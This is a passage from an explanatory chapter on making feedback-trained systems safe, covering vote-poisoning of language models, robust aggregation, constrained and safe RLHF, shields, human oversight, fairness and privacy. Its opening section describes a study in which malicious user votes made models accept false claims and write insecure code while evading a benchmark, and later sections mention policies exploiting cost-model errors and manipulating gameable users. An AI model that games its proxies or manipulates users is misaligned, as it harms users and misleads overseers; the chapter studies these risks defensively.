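*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could poison a language model for everyone. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system. The team simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the result. The main tests used at most a few thousand training examples, of which a few hundred, or a tenth, were malicious votes.

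After training, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. It chose false financial news in 81%, up from 34%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It usually kept to its original answers about the animal and the news, and even in a trial where thousands of malicious votes made up half the data, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than change the facts it has learned. With a second training method, the multiple-choice effect was only about 11%, which they call comparable to the first method's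 result, although it is far smaller.

The experiment shows that votes can change which claims a model accepts, as well as its style. It doesn't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot, which may have safeguards that the team couldn't test. The amount of ordinary feedback also matters, although in the experiment the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. The false news still had a strong effect when ordinary examples outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1, but 200 malicious hearts would be only 0.2% of the 100,000 messages with hearts that Meta used to train its Love reward model.

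*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need a large set of false preferences to mislead this kind of training. This and the earlier result could both be right if planting one narrow claim is easier than redirecting the whole policy.

### Defences that can silence minorities

A system can limit how much each account counts. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, require that removing one voter's ratings change any score by at most a set amount, L. The average and the median both fail this test, because if only one person rates an item, that rating becomes the score. The team's alternative is to choose the score z that minimises

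z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where the θₙ are the ratings. The first term pulls the score towards zero, and each rating can pull it away only with a fixed force. With L = 0.5, a single rating of 10 produces a score of 0.5, and it takes 20 such ratings to reach 10. This stops a lone attacker, but five members of a small community who sincerely rate something at 10 get a score of only 2.5. An attacker with 20 accounts still gets the full 10. Requiring proof of identity would make extra accounts harder to open, but it would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

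Robust aggregation, such as taking a median, reduces the effect of extreme reports whether or not they are sincere. Suppose nine people slightly like a chatbot to mention calories in recipes and each give this a weight of 0.1, while two people recovering from eating disorders each give it −3. A chatbot that used the average, about −0.46, would leave calories out, but one that used the median, 0.1, would include them. The algorithm can't distinguish these two people from two others who report −3 because they are exaggerating.

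In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) found a similar problem in simulations of hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Several rules designed to resist faulty hospitals gave less influence to whichever honest hospital sent the most unusual updates. In heart disease data, this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the training data, but in two other datasets it tended to be a larger one. Weighting hospitals by how much data they had created a different problem. In a set of skin images, one centre held 53% of the training data, so the weighted median always matched that centre's update.

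Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts, is designed to resist campaigns by favouring notes that people with opposing views find helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran its published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters worked together against helpful notes from one political side, they blocked all of those notes and left others almost unaffected. With more polarised or partisan raters, as few as 5% could block nearly all of the targeted notes.

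The algorithm ignores raters who agree with its verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In the simulations, this filter stopped working once about 12% of raters consistently voted down helpful notes, because their votes had begun to influence the verdicts. It would also remove a sincere rater who disagrees with the verdict 40% of the time.

Other forms of anomaly detection share this weakness. If patients with a rare disease discover that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, they may all vote against the same answer in one afternoon, which looks like an attack. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most spammers are statistically similar to good annotators, and that some filters mainly remove honest people who disagree. Removing more annotators usually reduced the range of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The choice of filter can also change the outcome.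 In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Estimating each group's opinion separately can help distinguish dissent from spam, but requires more data. *NUTMEG* (2025) finds that its method needs more annotations per item as a minority gets smaller. If a minority makes up 10% of annotators and three people label each item at random, about 73% of items get no label from that minority. With 15 people per item, about 21% still get none.

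Delaying updates gives developers time to notice a campaign before the policy learns from it, but this only works if someone uses the time to look. Nobody appears to have published a test of this defence. Waiting also has drawbacks. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a Community Note appears, by which time most of the post's audience has already seen it. If a system waits for 100 votes before learning about a topic, it may wait an hour for a popular topic and over three months for one that gets a vote a day.

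Independent checks compare the policy with evidence that an attacker doesn't control. A fact-checker could have caught the false financial news if they had known to ask about it. Questions of taste or values have no agreed answers, so checkers may rely on their own views and mistake an unfamiliar preference for sabotage. But checks can also protect a minority. In Truong's simulations, the coordinated campaign cut the publication rate of targeted notes from about 20% to 1%. An outsider could spot that drop, but would need a reliable way to tell which notes belonged to the targeted side, because the algorithm's own estimates of political slant can be inaccurate.

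## Limits built into the learning problem

Combining feedback robustly can stop a few people from steering a shared policy, but a policy can do harm even when all its feedback is honest. Designers can also limit what the policy may do to earn its reward.

### A budget for harm

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost is a number that measures harm, such as collisions, offensive answers or annoyance. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the aim is to find the policy π that

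maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget.

Suppose a health app can be quiet or insistent each day. A quiet day has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, an insistent day has a reward of 6 and a cost of 5, and the average daily cost must not exceed 2. If the app is insistent on a fraction p of days, its average reward is 4 + 2p and its average cost is 1 + 4p. The cost reaches the limit at p = 1/4, so the best policy is to be insistent on a quarter of days, which gives an average reward of 4.5.

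This policy meets the limit on average cost even though the cost of each insistent day is two and a half times that limit. The average would be the same if a quarter of users had an insistent app every day and the others never did, which is one reason to set separate limits for different groups.

### Putting a price on cost

Most algorithms enforce the budget through a price on cost. The price, λ, is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the objective that includes it is the *Lagrangian*:

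L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning in which each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. A policy within the budget scores at least its true reward, because the subtracted term is zero or negative. The highest score at any λ is therefore at least the best reward possible within the budget, and the algorithm searches for the λ that minimizes this highest score.

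In the app example, L = 4 + 2p − λ(4p − 1). If λ is below 0.5, constant insistence has the highest score, 6 − 3λ. If λ is above 0.5, constant quiet does, with 4 + λ. The highest score is therefore smallest at λ = 0.5, where it is 4.5, the same as the best reward within the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that these two values always match if some policy stays strictly below every limit, as the quiet one does here. The multiplier here is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget, so raising the budget from 2 to 3 would add 0.5 to the reward.

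In practice, the algorithm doesn't know the right price, so it alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then changes the price according to the cost it has measured:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. With α = 0.2 and a starting price of zero, the app behaves as follows.

| Round | λ | Best behaviour at this price | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
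| 1 | 0 | Insistent | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Quiet | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Insistent | 5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | Quiet | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Quiet | 1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Quiet | 1 | 0.4 |

Rounds 3 to 6 then repeat forever. The policy is insistent in one round out of four, which is the right share, but neither the penalty nor the policy ever settles.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result. If the price updates continue while the system is in use, it meets the limits in the long run, and its average reward falls short of the best possible within those limits by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that measurements are unbiased, that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, and that the system uses the best available policy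 at every price. The guarantee doesn't hold if a developer stops the updates and releases the latest policy. In the example, that policy would be either constant insistence, at a cost of 5, or constant quiet, with a reward of only 4. Fixing the price at 0.5 doesn't help, because every mixture of the two then scores the same as constant insistence. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the current price as an input, and keep updating the price during use.

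This cycling is a problem for developers of language models, who usually want a single finished model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reduces the swings by adding a correction to both steps.

If no policy can meet the limit, the penalty weight λ rises forever. With a budget of 0.5, even the quiet app exceeds the limit, and λ would grow by at least 0.1 in every round. This can easily happen when people supply the limits, for example if one housemate wants the living room at least 21°C and another wants it at most 19°C. CeRAI's *Human-in-the-loop for Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a research project that treats people as the source of constraints, lists how to detect such conflicts among its research questions.

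### Averages, worst cases and single actions

A limit on expected cost relies on the designers' estimate of that cost. A worst-case limit must hold under every estimate they consider plausible, while a per-action limit must hold each time the system acts. Suppose the designers of the health app think a quiet day might cost up to 1.5 and an insistent day up to 7.5.

| A limit of 2 on | Share of insistent days | Average reward |
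|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25% | 4.5 |
| Expected cost in the worst plausible case | 8% | 4.17 |
| The cost of each day | 0% | 4 |

The worst-case limit protects against mistaken estimates only within the range the designers considered. It is also harder to enforce. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the Lagrangian may not match the original problem when limits are worst-case, so finding the right penalty for breaking the limit may not yield the best policy.

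### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained learning to a chatbot. Annotators checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's score is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. At first the team required a score of zero or below for every possible answer. Because training could not readily guarantee this, they applied the limit to the average score instead and adjusted a multiplier during training.

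Over three rounds of training, the share of test answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers also became more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, since each round brought new annotations and the second and third added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost score, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive method.

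Designers who use a fixed weight, like those Meta put on hearts and helpfulness, choose how heavily to penalise harm and accept whatever amount results. If they set a threshold instead, they choose how much harm to allow, and the weight of the penalty changes as the policy improves. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, makes a similar case for thresholds, arguing that under a fixed weight a high enough reward can outweigh a breach of the limit.

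A limit on average cost still allows an overcautious answer to one person to offset a dangerous answer to another, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is harmful. The team tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero but which still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

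RePO counts negative costs as zero, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones. The usual theory no longer applies, because it needs a policy that meets the limit with room to spare, and the average of costs that are never negative can't be below zero. RePO therefore uses a penalty that only grows, up to a cap. When both methods started from the same model, the cost model rated 96.1% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 90.6% of Safe RLHF's. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 72.0% of RePO's answers safe, compared with 51.2% of Safe RLHF's. RePO aims to keep every answer within the limit, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee this.

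In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on the average but penalise any excess at a fixed rate. Exceeding the limit is then worthwhile only if the extra reward is larger than the penalty, so a high enough rate keeps the excess as small as the designers wish. The proof covers only the exact best policy, which training may not find. The team used a moderate rate without calculating whether it was high enough for the theorem to apply.

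These penalties look alike but lead to different policies in the app example.

| The penalty is λ times | Best policy |
|---|---|
| The average cost | Constant insistence if λ is below 0.5, constant quiet if it is above |
| The amount by which the average cost exceeds 2 | Insistent on a quarter of days if λ is above 0.5 |
| The average of each day's excess over 2 | Constant quiet if λ is above 2/3 |

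None of these methods checks whether the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts set aside before training. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

mean + t × s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers and t depends on the accepted risk of error. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model. For a limit of zero and a 10% risk, suppose the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. With 400 answers, the bound is about −0.24 and the model passes. With 25 answers, it is about 0.55 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence.

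The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a model over the limit. This guarantee assumes that the average of the test costs is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The method never returned a model over the limit in 30 trials, which is encouraging but also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The average can also hide a few catastrophes. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference policy. The new policy should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. If the reference is the quiet app, being insistent on a quarter of days breaks this rule, because the quiet app never has a cost of 5. If the reference itself risks high costs, the rule allows the new policy the same risk.

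### When the cost score is wrong

All these methods limit the cost score, not the harm itself. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time, up from 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference, so the cost model still learned from labels they often disagreed on. It told safe answers from unsafe ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

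Some of the cost model's errors were systematic. Pandit and colleagues describe a novelist who asked how a character could pick a lock. The response said that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model rated this harmless answer unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. It gave the same rating to a refusal that warned against "social engineering".

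Training on comparisons can cause a similar error. When two answers are both harmless, the comparison still trains the cost model to give the slightly less harmless one a higher cost score. Six answers to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and lead the model to score a safe answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues instead trained their cost model on the labels alone, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. But under their labelling rule, any information with a possible harmful use is unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. A model that reproduces this rule accurately can still refuse help that many people would consider harmless.

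Missed harm is more dangerous because the system then appears to be complying in the records. Suppose people rate the health app as soon as a message arrives and give an insistent day a cost of 2, when the annoyance that builds up later makes it 5. The average recorded cost can then never exceed the budget, so the learned policy is insistent every day. A per-action limit of 2 also permits this. A test on new data would not reveal the error because it would use the same ratings.

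A cost model is also a proxy, and the policy can exploit its errors just as it exploits a reward model's. When training limits the predicted cost, the policy gains most from harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, which also limits what it can learn. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the new policy π. Here π₀ is the trusted policy, usually the original model. The penalty is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives.

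A cap on divergence from the trusted policy limits how common any behaviour can become. If the trusted policy behaves harmfully 1% of the time, a cap of 0.02 allows the learned policy to do so at most about 3.6% of the time, but a cap of 1 allows up to about 36%. For a language model, the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of only 0.005 per token reaches a total of 1 in a 200-token answer. A penalty without a cap guarantees less because a large enough reward can outweigh it, as with gameable users.

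This method doesn't use the cost score, so errors in the score don't weaken it. But it assumes that the trusted policy is trustworthy. In *Safe RLHF*, the starting model gave harmful answers more than half the time, so staying close to it would have preserved much of that harm.

Other algorithms limit the change at each update instead of the total change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, discusses one called Constrained Policy Optimization. In theory, this algorithm stays close to the cost limit throughout training, but practical versions rely on approximations. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, methods with an adaptive multiplier kept to the limits more consistently than it did. Neither approach guarantees that any single run will be safe.

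### Keeping to the limits while learning

The app in the table above begins with an insistent round because the price starts at zero. This may not matter in a simulation, but it does when real people receive the messages. *Safe exploration* requires a system to stay within its limits while it is learning as well as afterwards.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this by adding η log(margin) to the objective, where the margin is the unused part of the budget and η is a small weight. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero, which keeps the policy away from the limit. In the app example, the objective becomes

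4 + 2p + η log(1 − 4p)

and its maximum leaves a margin of 2η. With η = 0.1, the app ends up insistent on 20% of days, with a cost of 1.8 and a reward of 4.4. It can start quiet and become more insistent in small steps without ever exceeding the budget.

The algorithm estimates the margin from people's yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer is safe. Because these judgements are noisy, it uses a pessimistic estimate and takes smaller steps near the limit. It also tries slightly altered policies to see which changes people prefer, and these policies must meet the limits too. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs meets the limits. In their experiments the margin stayed positive throughout, while a method with an adaptive multiplier repeatedly crossed the limit but got closer to the best reward.

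The proof requires a starting policy known to be safe and a known formula linking people's judgements to the underlying cost. It can also require an enormous number of judgements, since halving the error multiplies the main term in the theoretical requirement by 256. The limit still applies to each policy's average cost, so individual answers can be harmful. The pessimistic estimate allows for random mistakes, but if people consistently overlook a harm, the policy may exceed the true limit throughout training.

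Robots face the same problem. *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) points out that a robot that learns purely by trial and error can't avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Safe exploration therefore needs prior knowledge. Suppose a robot arm must not press with more than 50 newtons. It presses with 10 newtons when it touches something at 0.1 metres per second, and its designers assume that the force rises by at most 100 newtons for each extra metre per second. The robot may then try speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. If it measures only 30 newtons there, it may go up to 0.7. These speeds are no longer guaranteed to be safe if the force rises faster than assumed, for example when the arm traps a hand against a table.

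### Blocking unsafe actions

A *shield* checks each action before the system carries it out. Suppose a robot must move no faster than 0.3 metres per second near people, and its policy would otherwise select 0.8. The article on human-centred robot learning describes three shield designs. *Action masking* removes all speeds above 0.3 before the policy chooses. *Action replacement* substitutes a safe action, such as stopping, and *action projection* substitutes the closest safe action, here 0.3. The driving rule in HeartSteps is a simple shield.

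A shield can guarantee that no forbidden action gets through, which a limit on an average can't. This prevents harm only if the system correctly predicts what each action will do, the sensors detect the people nearby and at least one safe action is always available. If the people who labelled the detector's training images often missed anyone crouching, the shield will let the robot move at full speed near a crouching person.

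The policy may also fail to learn the limit. If the shield reduces an action from 0.8 to 0.3 but the algorithm credits the reward to 0.8, training keeps reinforcing the unsafe choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests recording how often the shield intervenes and checking whether the rate falls during training. If it doesn't, the policy probably still depends on the shield and would be dangerous without it. The book also notes that the safety boundary for a language model is partly social. A chatbot's shield therefore usually needs a model of human judgement, which has the same errors as a cost model.

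A system can take the limit into account while it generates an action, instead of blocking the action once it is finished. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves a language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

### When people take over

A person can act as the shield by watching the system and taking control when something looks dangerous. This needs no mathematical model of danger, but people get tired, react late and may be overcautious. Constant supervision also takes a lot of human time, so some researchers train an *intervention model* to decide when a person should take over.

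In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan compared such methods in a driving simulator. College students with little or no experience of the simulator used a keyboard to supervise a car as it learned to drive, while the team added random delays and changes of speed to imitate remote control. In two methods, PVP and RLIF, the students watched constantly and took over when they saw fit. A third, failure detection, learned to imitate people's decisions to take over.

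The team's own method, AGSA, instead learns from ratings. When its intervention model hands over control, the person drives briefly, then says whether the handover was needed and whether they drove better than last time. The car's policy loses a point for the action just before each handover and doesn't copy the person's driving, which may be poor. Safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

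| Method | Steps that involved a person | Safety cost during training | Test drives completed | Anxiety (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 17% | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% | 4.3 |
| Failure detection | 47% | 66 | 0% | 2.2 |
| AGSA | 40% | 51 | 40% | 2.0 |

AGSA needed the least supervision and had the lowest safety cost during training, which supports asking people for ratings instead of split-second decisions. But training was far from safe, and the trained car still failed 60% of its test drives. Its safety cost per test drive was 5.8, compared with 3.9 for RLIF, perhaps partly because the AGSA car drove further. The team ran each method only three times.

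Xue and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how well the car and the person perform together during training. The possible shortfall is 2ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error in the reward learned from people's ratings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted return can't exceed 100. An error of 0.005 allows a shortfall of 100, so the proof guarantees nothing in that case. The method also assumes that people rate accurately. If they consistently fail to recognise a danger, the intervention model will learn not to request help with it.

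### Being safe and feeling safe

The anxiety scores and safety costs measure different things, so someone can feel calmer without being any safer. RLIF and failure detection had almost the same safety cost during training, but the students' anxiety was 4.3 with RLIF and 2.2 with failure detection. Xue and colleagues explain that people are less stressed when they aren't directly responsible for preventing accidents. The students were supervising a simulated car and were never in danger, so their scores are only indirect evidence of how safe people would feel around a real robot.

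*Perceived safety*, or how safe people feel, still matters. A robot arm that always stops a centimetre from someone's face may never touch them, but few people would want to work beside it. Designers can set a separate limit on reported discomfort. If they instead add discomfort to physical risk, a robot could make up for more collisions by making people feel safer, just as safe answers made up for harmful ones under an average limit.

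## Fairness, privacy and consent among the people affected

People who share a home can't each have their own temperature, so the designers of a learning thermostat have to settle whose comfort counts. Elmalaki (2021), in *FaiR-IoT*, designed a system for this problem and applied the same design to a driving aid. (IoT is the "Internet of Things", everyday devices with sensors and network connections.)

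The system has three Q-learning layers. The bottom layer learns which action suits one person in each situation, and it keeps learning as that person's behaviour changes. The middle layer handles differences between people by adjusting how often the system acts and how long it waits before judging the result. If someone reacts slowly and the wait is too short, the algorithm credits their reaction to the wrong action. The top layer combines the actions chosen for people who share a space.

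The driving aid warns of a collision with the car ahead and uses only the lower two layers. Elmalaki simulated a moderate, an aggressive and a slow driver, and scored 32 combinations of timings by how often warnings were missing or unnecessary. The best combination for the aggressive driver, in which the system acted every 3.25 seconds and evaluated the results after 27.5 seconds, was the worst for the moderate driver. The algorithm found the best combination for the aggressive and slow drivers and the second best for the moderate driver. When the driver changed partway through a simulation, the system adapted to the new one.

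### Sharing a thermostat

In the smart home, the top layer gives each of three occupants a weight and sets the thermostat to the weighted average of their preferred temperatures. If they want 72, 75 and 78°F and have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the target is about 76°F. When the reward was the occupants' total comfort, the learned policy gave all the weight to one of them. Elmalaki attributes this to that person spending the most time at home and so contributing most to the total.

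Elmalaki then added a fairness term based on the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the occupants' average weights divided by their mean. The averages count recent weights more heavily. For three people, the coefficient ranges from zero when they have equal control to √3, or about 1.73, when one person has all of it. With the new term, control moved from person to person and the coefficient fell by 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, but the policy no longer reached the highest total comfort.

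Equal control does not guarantee equal comfort. Suppose two people want 72°F and a third wants 78°F. Equal weights give a target of 74°F, 2 degrees from what the first two want and 4 degrees from what the third wants, yet the coefficient is zero. The formula also counts hours when someone is out and has no use for control.

Elmalaki reports that the system improved comfort by 42% over one fixed temperature and by 59% over another. These comparisons are weak because existing smart thermostats already follow schedules and respond to whether rooms are occupied. All the drivers and occupants were simulated, partly because the pandemic prevented experiments with people. As a result, nobody knows whether real housemates would find the result fair.

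The later *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) tracks satisfaction as well as control. Its algorithm records how often the thermostat's setting was within 2.5 degrees of what each person wanted, then adjusts the weight of the person whose record differs most from the others', whether better or worse. In a simulated home, the coefficient of variation was about 0.15, compared with more than 0.6 for FaiR-IoT. The satisfaction scores, which run from 0 to 1, look less favourable.

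| Method | Occupant 1 | Occupant 2 | Occupant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Taking turns | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Averaging the preferences | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Every occupant had a higher satisfaction score when they took turns than under FAIRO, and the lowest score with turn-taking was above FAIRO's highest. FAIRO was fairer only in that its scores were closer together. The real difference in satisfaction may be smaller, because the score depends on the thermostat's setting, and turn-taking changed that setting every six minutes, probably too fast for a house's temperature to follow. The occupants' estimated comfort also varied somewhat more with turn-taking.

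FAIRO helped the worst-off household when three simulated households shared a limited water supply. The lowest household score was 0.54 with FAIRO, 0.46 with turn-taking and 0.21 with equal shares. A measure of equality alone would not distinguish this improvement from the loss in the shared home, so designers also need to check how well the worst-off person fares.

### What an average hides

Suppose a policy has a harm score of 1 for 2% of users and 0 for everyone else. The average is 0.02, well below a limit of 0.05. The chatbot that learned to encourage bad habits in the gameable 2% could pass such a test.

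In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) found a similar problem in simulated buildings. They had a language model write the reward for the energy system and used 13,440 real votes on thermal comfort to estimate how satisfied different groups would be. When the reward covered only energy, satisfaction was 0.85 for young men and 0.12 for women aged 65 and over. The average across the four groups, weighted by votes, was 0.74, only 0.02 lower than it would have been without the older women.

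After the language model received each group's score, it wrote a reward that raised the older women's satisfaction to 0.80 and everyone else's to 1, while costs fell by 3%. This improvement is hard to explain, because Zaregarizi and Yavari say the policy had no direct control over room temperatures. The estimate of what older women prefer is also based on only 298 votes, compared with 4,503 for young men.

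A limit can apply to the overall average, each group's average or the worst-off person. In the table, the harmed 2% all belong to a group that makes up a tenth of users.

| A limit of 0.05 on | Highest cost | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|
| The average over everyone | 0.02 | Yes |
| Each group's average | 0.20 | No |
| The worst-off person's cost | 1 | No |

Group limits work only if the designers choose the right groups. If the designers had divided users by sex and the harmed people had been spread evenly between the two groups, each group would have averaged 0.02. Checking groups also requires personal details such as age or disability, which users may not want to share.

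Measuring harm in a smaller group requires a larger overall sample. If a harm affects about 5% of a group, estimating that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 members of the group. A random sample would need about 18,000 users to include that many from a group that makes up 10% of all users, and about 91,000 for a group that makes up 2%. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Stricter tests would reduce that chance but miss more real harm.

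Limiting harm to the worst-off person requires an estimate for every individual, often from very little data. If 1,000 people each find an app annoying on one day in five, there is a 95% chance that after 30 days at least one of them will have recorded 13 or more bad days, more than twice the expected six. A policy that responded to the highest figure would be reacting to chance. Partial pooling reduces this noise, but it also pulls the estimate for someone who is badly affected towards the average. One compromise is to limit the average harm among the worst-affected 5% of users. In the example with 2% harmed, that average is 0.4, so the policy would fail.

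A shortage of data about a group can put it at a disadvantage. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that used records of 88,666 job applications to test ways of choosing whom to interview. Ordinary prediction models, which tend to favour groups with a proven record, selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A contextual bandit that also explored less familiar kinds of applicant more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic people selected, and the estimated quality of those selected rose. Exploration can make a policy fairer, but it involves experimenting on people.

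### What an adaptation reveals

A heating system that adapts to someone's routine can also reveal it. *adaPARL* (Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki, 2023) describes a system in which a trusted device in the home reads the sensors, learns the policy and sends only the chosen temperature to a company's server, where an eavesdropper can see it. In a simulated home, the eavesdropper sorted these temperatures into four clusters, which matched the resident's activities with 86% accuracy. Anyone who knows how people usually heat their homes could then guess when the resident slept or went out.

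The article measures this leak by *mutual information*:

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [ p(s, a) / (p(s) p(a)) ]

where s is the resident's activity and a is the temperature. If the temperature doesn't depend on the activity, the result is zero. If there are four equally common activities, each with its own temperature, the result is 2 bits, which is enough to identify the activity every time.

The leak grows as the policy learns what the resident likes. adaPARL predicts how large it will become and sets a threshold at, for example, 80% of that maximum. Above the threshold, the reward changes from the comfort score R to

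(1 − ζ)R − ζI

where ζ sets the importance of privacy. With ζ = 0.6, a comfort score of 1 and a leak of 1.45 bits, the reward falls from 1 to −0.47. The threshold differs from person to person because regular habits are easier to learn and therefore leak sooner. Below it, the policy can learn what is comfortable without a penalty.

In the simulated home, adaPARL cut the leak from about 1.45 bits to 1 bit, and the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to 50%. Replacing half the temperatures with random ones left the accuracy at 65% and made the resident uncomfortable more often. The article reports large gains in comfort over other privacy methods, but gives different figures for them in different places. Comfort was still worse than with no privacy protection.

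Taherisadr and colleagues also tested adaPARL on 15 people who watched lectures on a laptop or in virtual reality. The system used brain signals and questionnaires to decide when to switch between the two or offer a break, and its reward was the person's quiz score. With adaPARL, the eavesdropper identified which of eight mental states a person was in with 44% accuracy, and quiz performance fell by 15%. With random actions, the eavesdropper was still 80% accurate, even though quiz performance fell by 20%.

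Individual results varied around these averages. The participant whose performance fell least, by 11%, was also the best protected, with an accuracy of 36%. The two whose performance fell most, by 19%, were the worst protected, with an accuracy of 49%. The group is too small to show why, but designers should check who loses the most performance in exchange for privacy, as well as the average loss.

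adaPARL penalises the link between an activity and the temperature at the same moment, but a sequence of settings can reveal more. One low setting may be ambiguous, whereas a low setting that begins at eight o'clock every weekday probably means that someone has gone to work. The penalty also sets no limit on how much information can leak.

Another approach is to send less data out of the home. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built to run on a device in the home. Users who are dissatisfied with its answers can choose to send their less sensitive requests to a larger model elsewhere. This protects people from the company that runs the server but not from each other, since a housemate who reads the heating log can still learn when someone came home.

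### Agreeing to be experimented on

When a policy explores, it experiments on its users. In a clinical trial, researchers explain the experiment beforehand, an ethics committee reviews it, and participants agree to take part and can withdraw. Researchers can't tell participants exactly what a learning policy will do, but they can describe its limits, such as the bounds HeartSteps puts on the probability of sending a suggestion.

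Consumer companies usually rely on general terms of service for consent, though few people read them, and can change a learned policy whenever they like. Cursor can retrain its coding model in about five hours, so a description of the current version could be out of date the same day. Companies can reply that every product changes, and that trying a change on a few people first is safer than releasing it to everyone untested. This is a good defence of testing two menu layouts, but a weaker one of testing whether a warmer chatbot makes lonely people return more often, because the people in that test might object if they knew its purpose. The potential harm should therefore determine how explicit the consent has to be.

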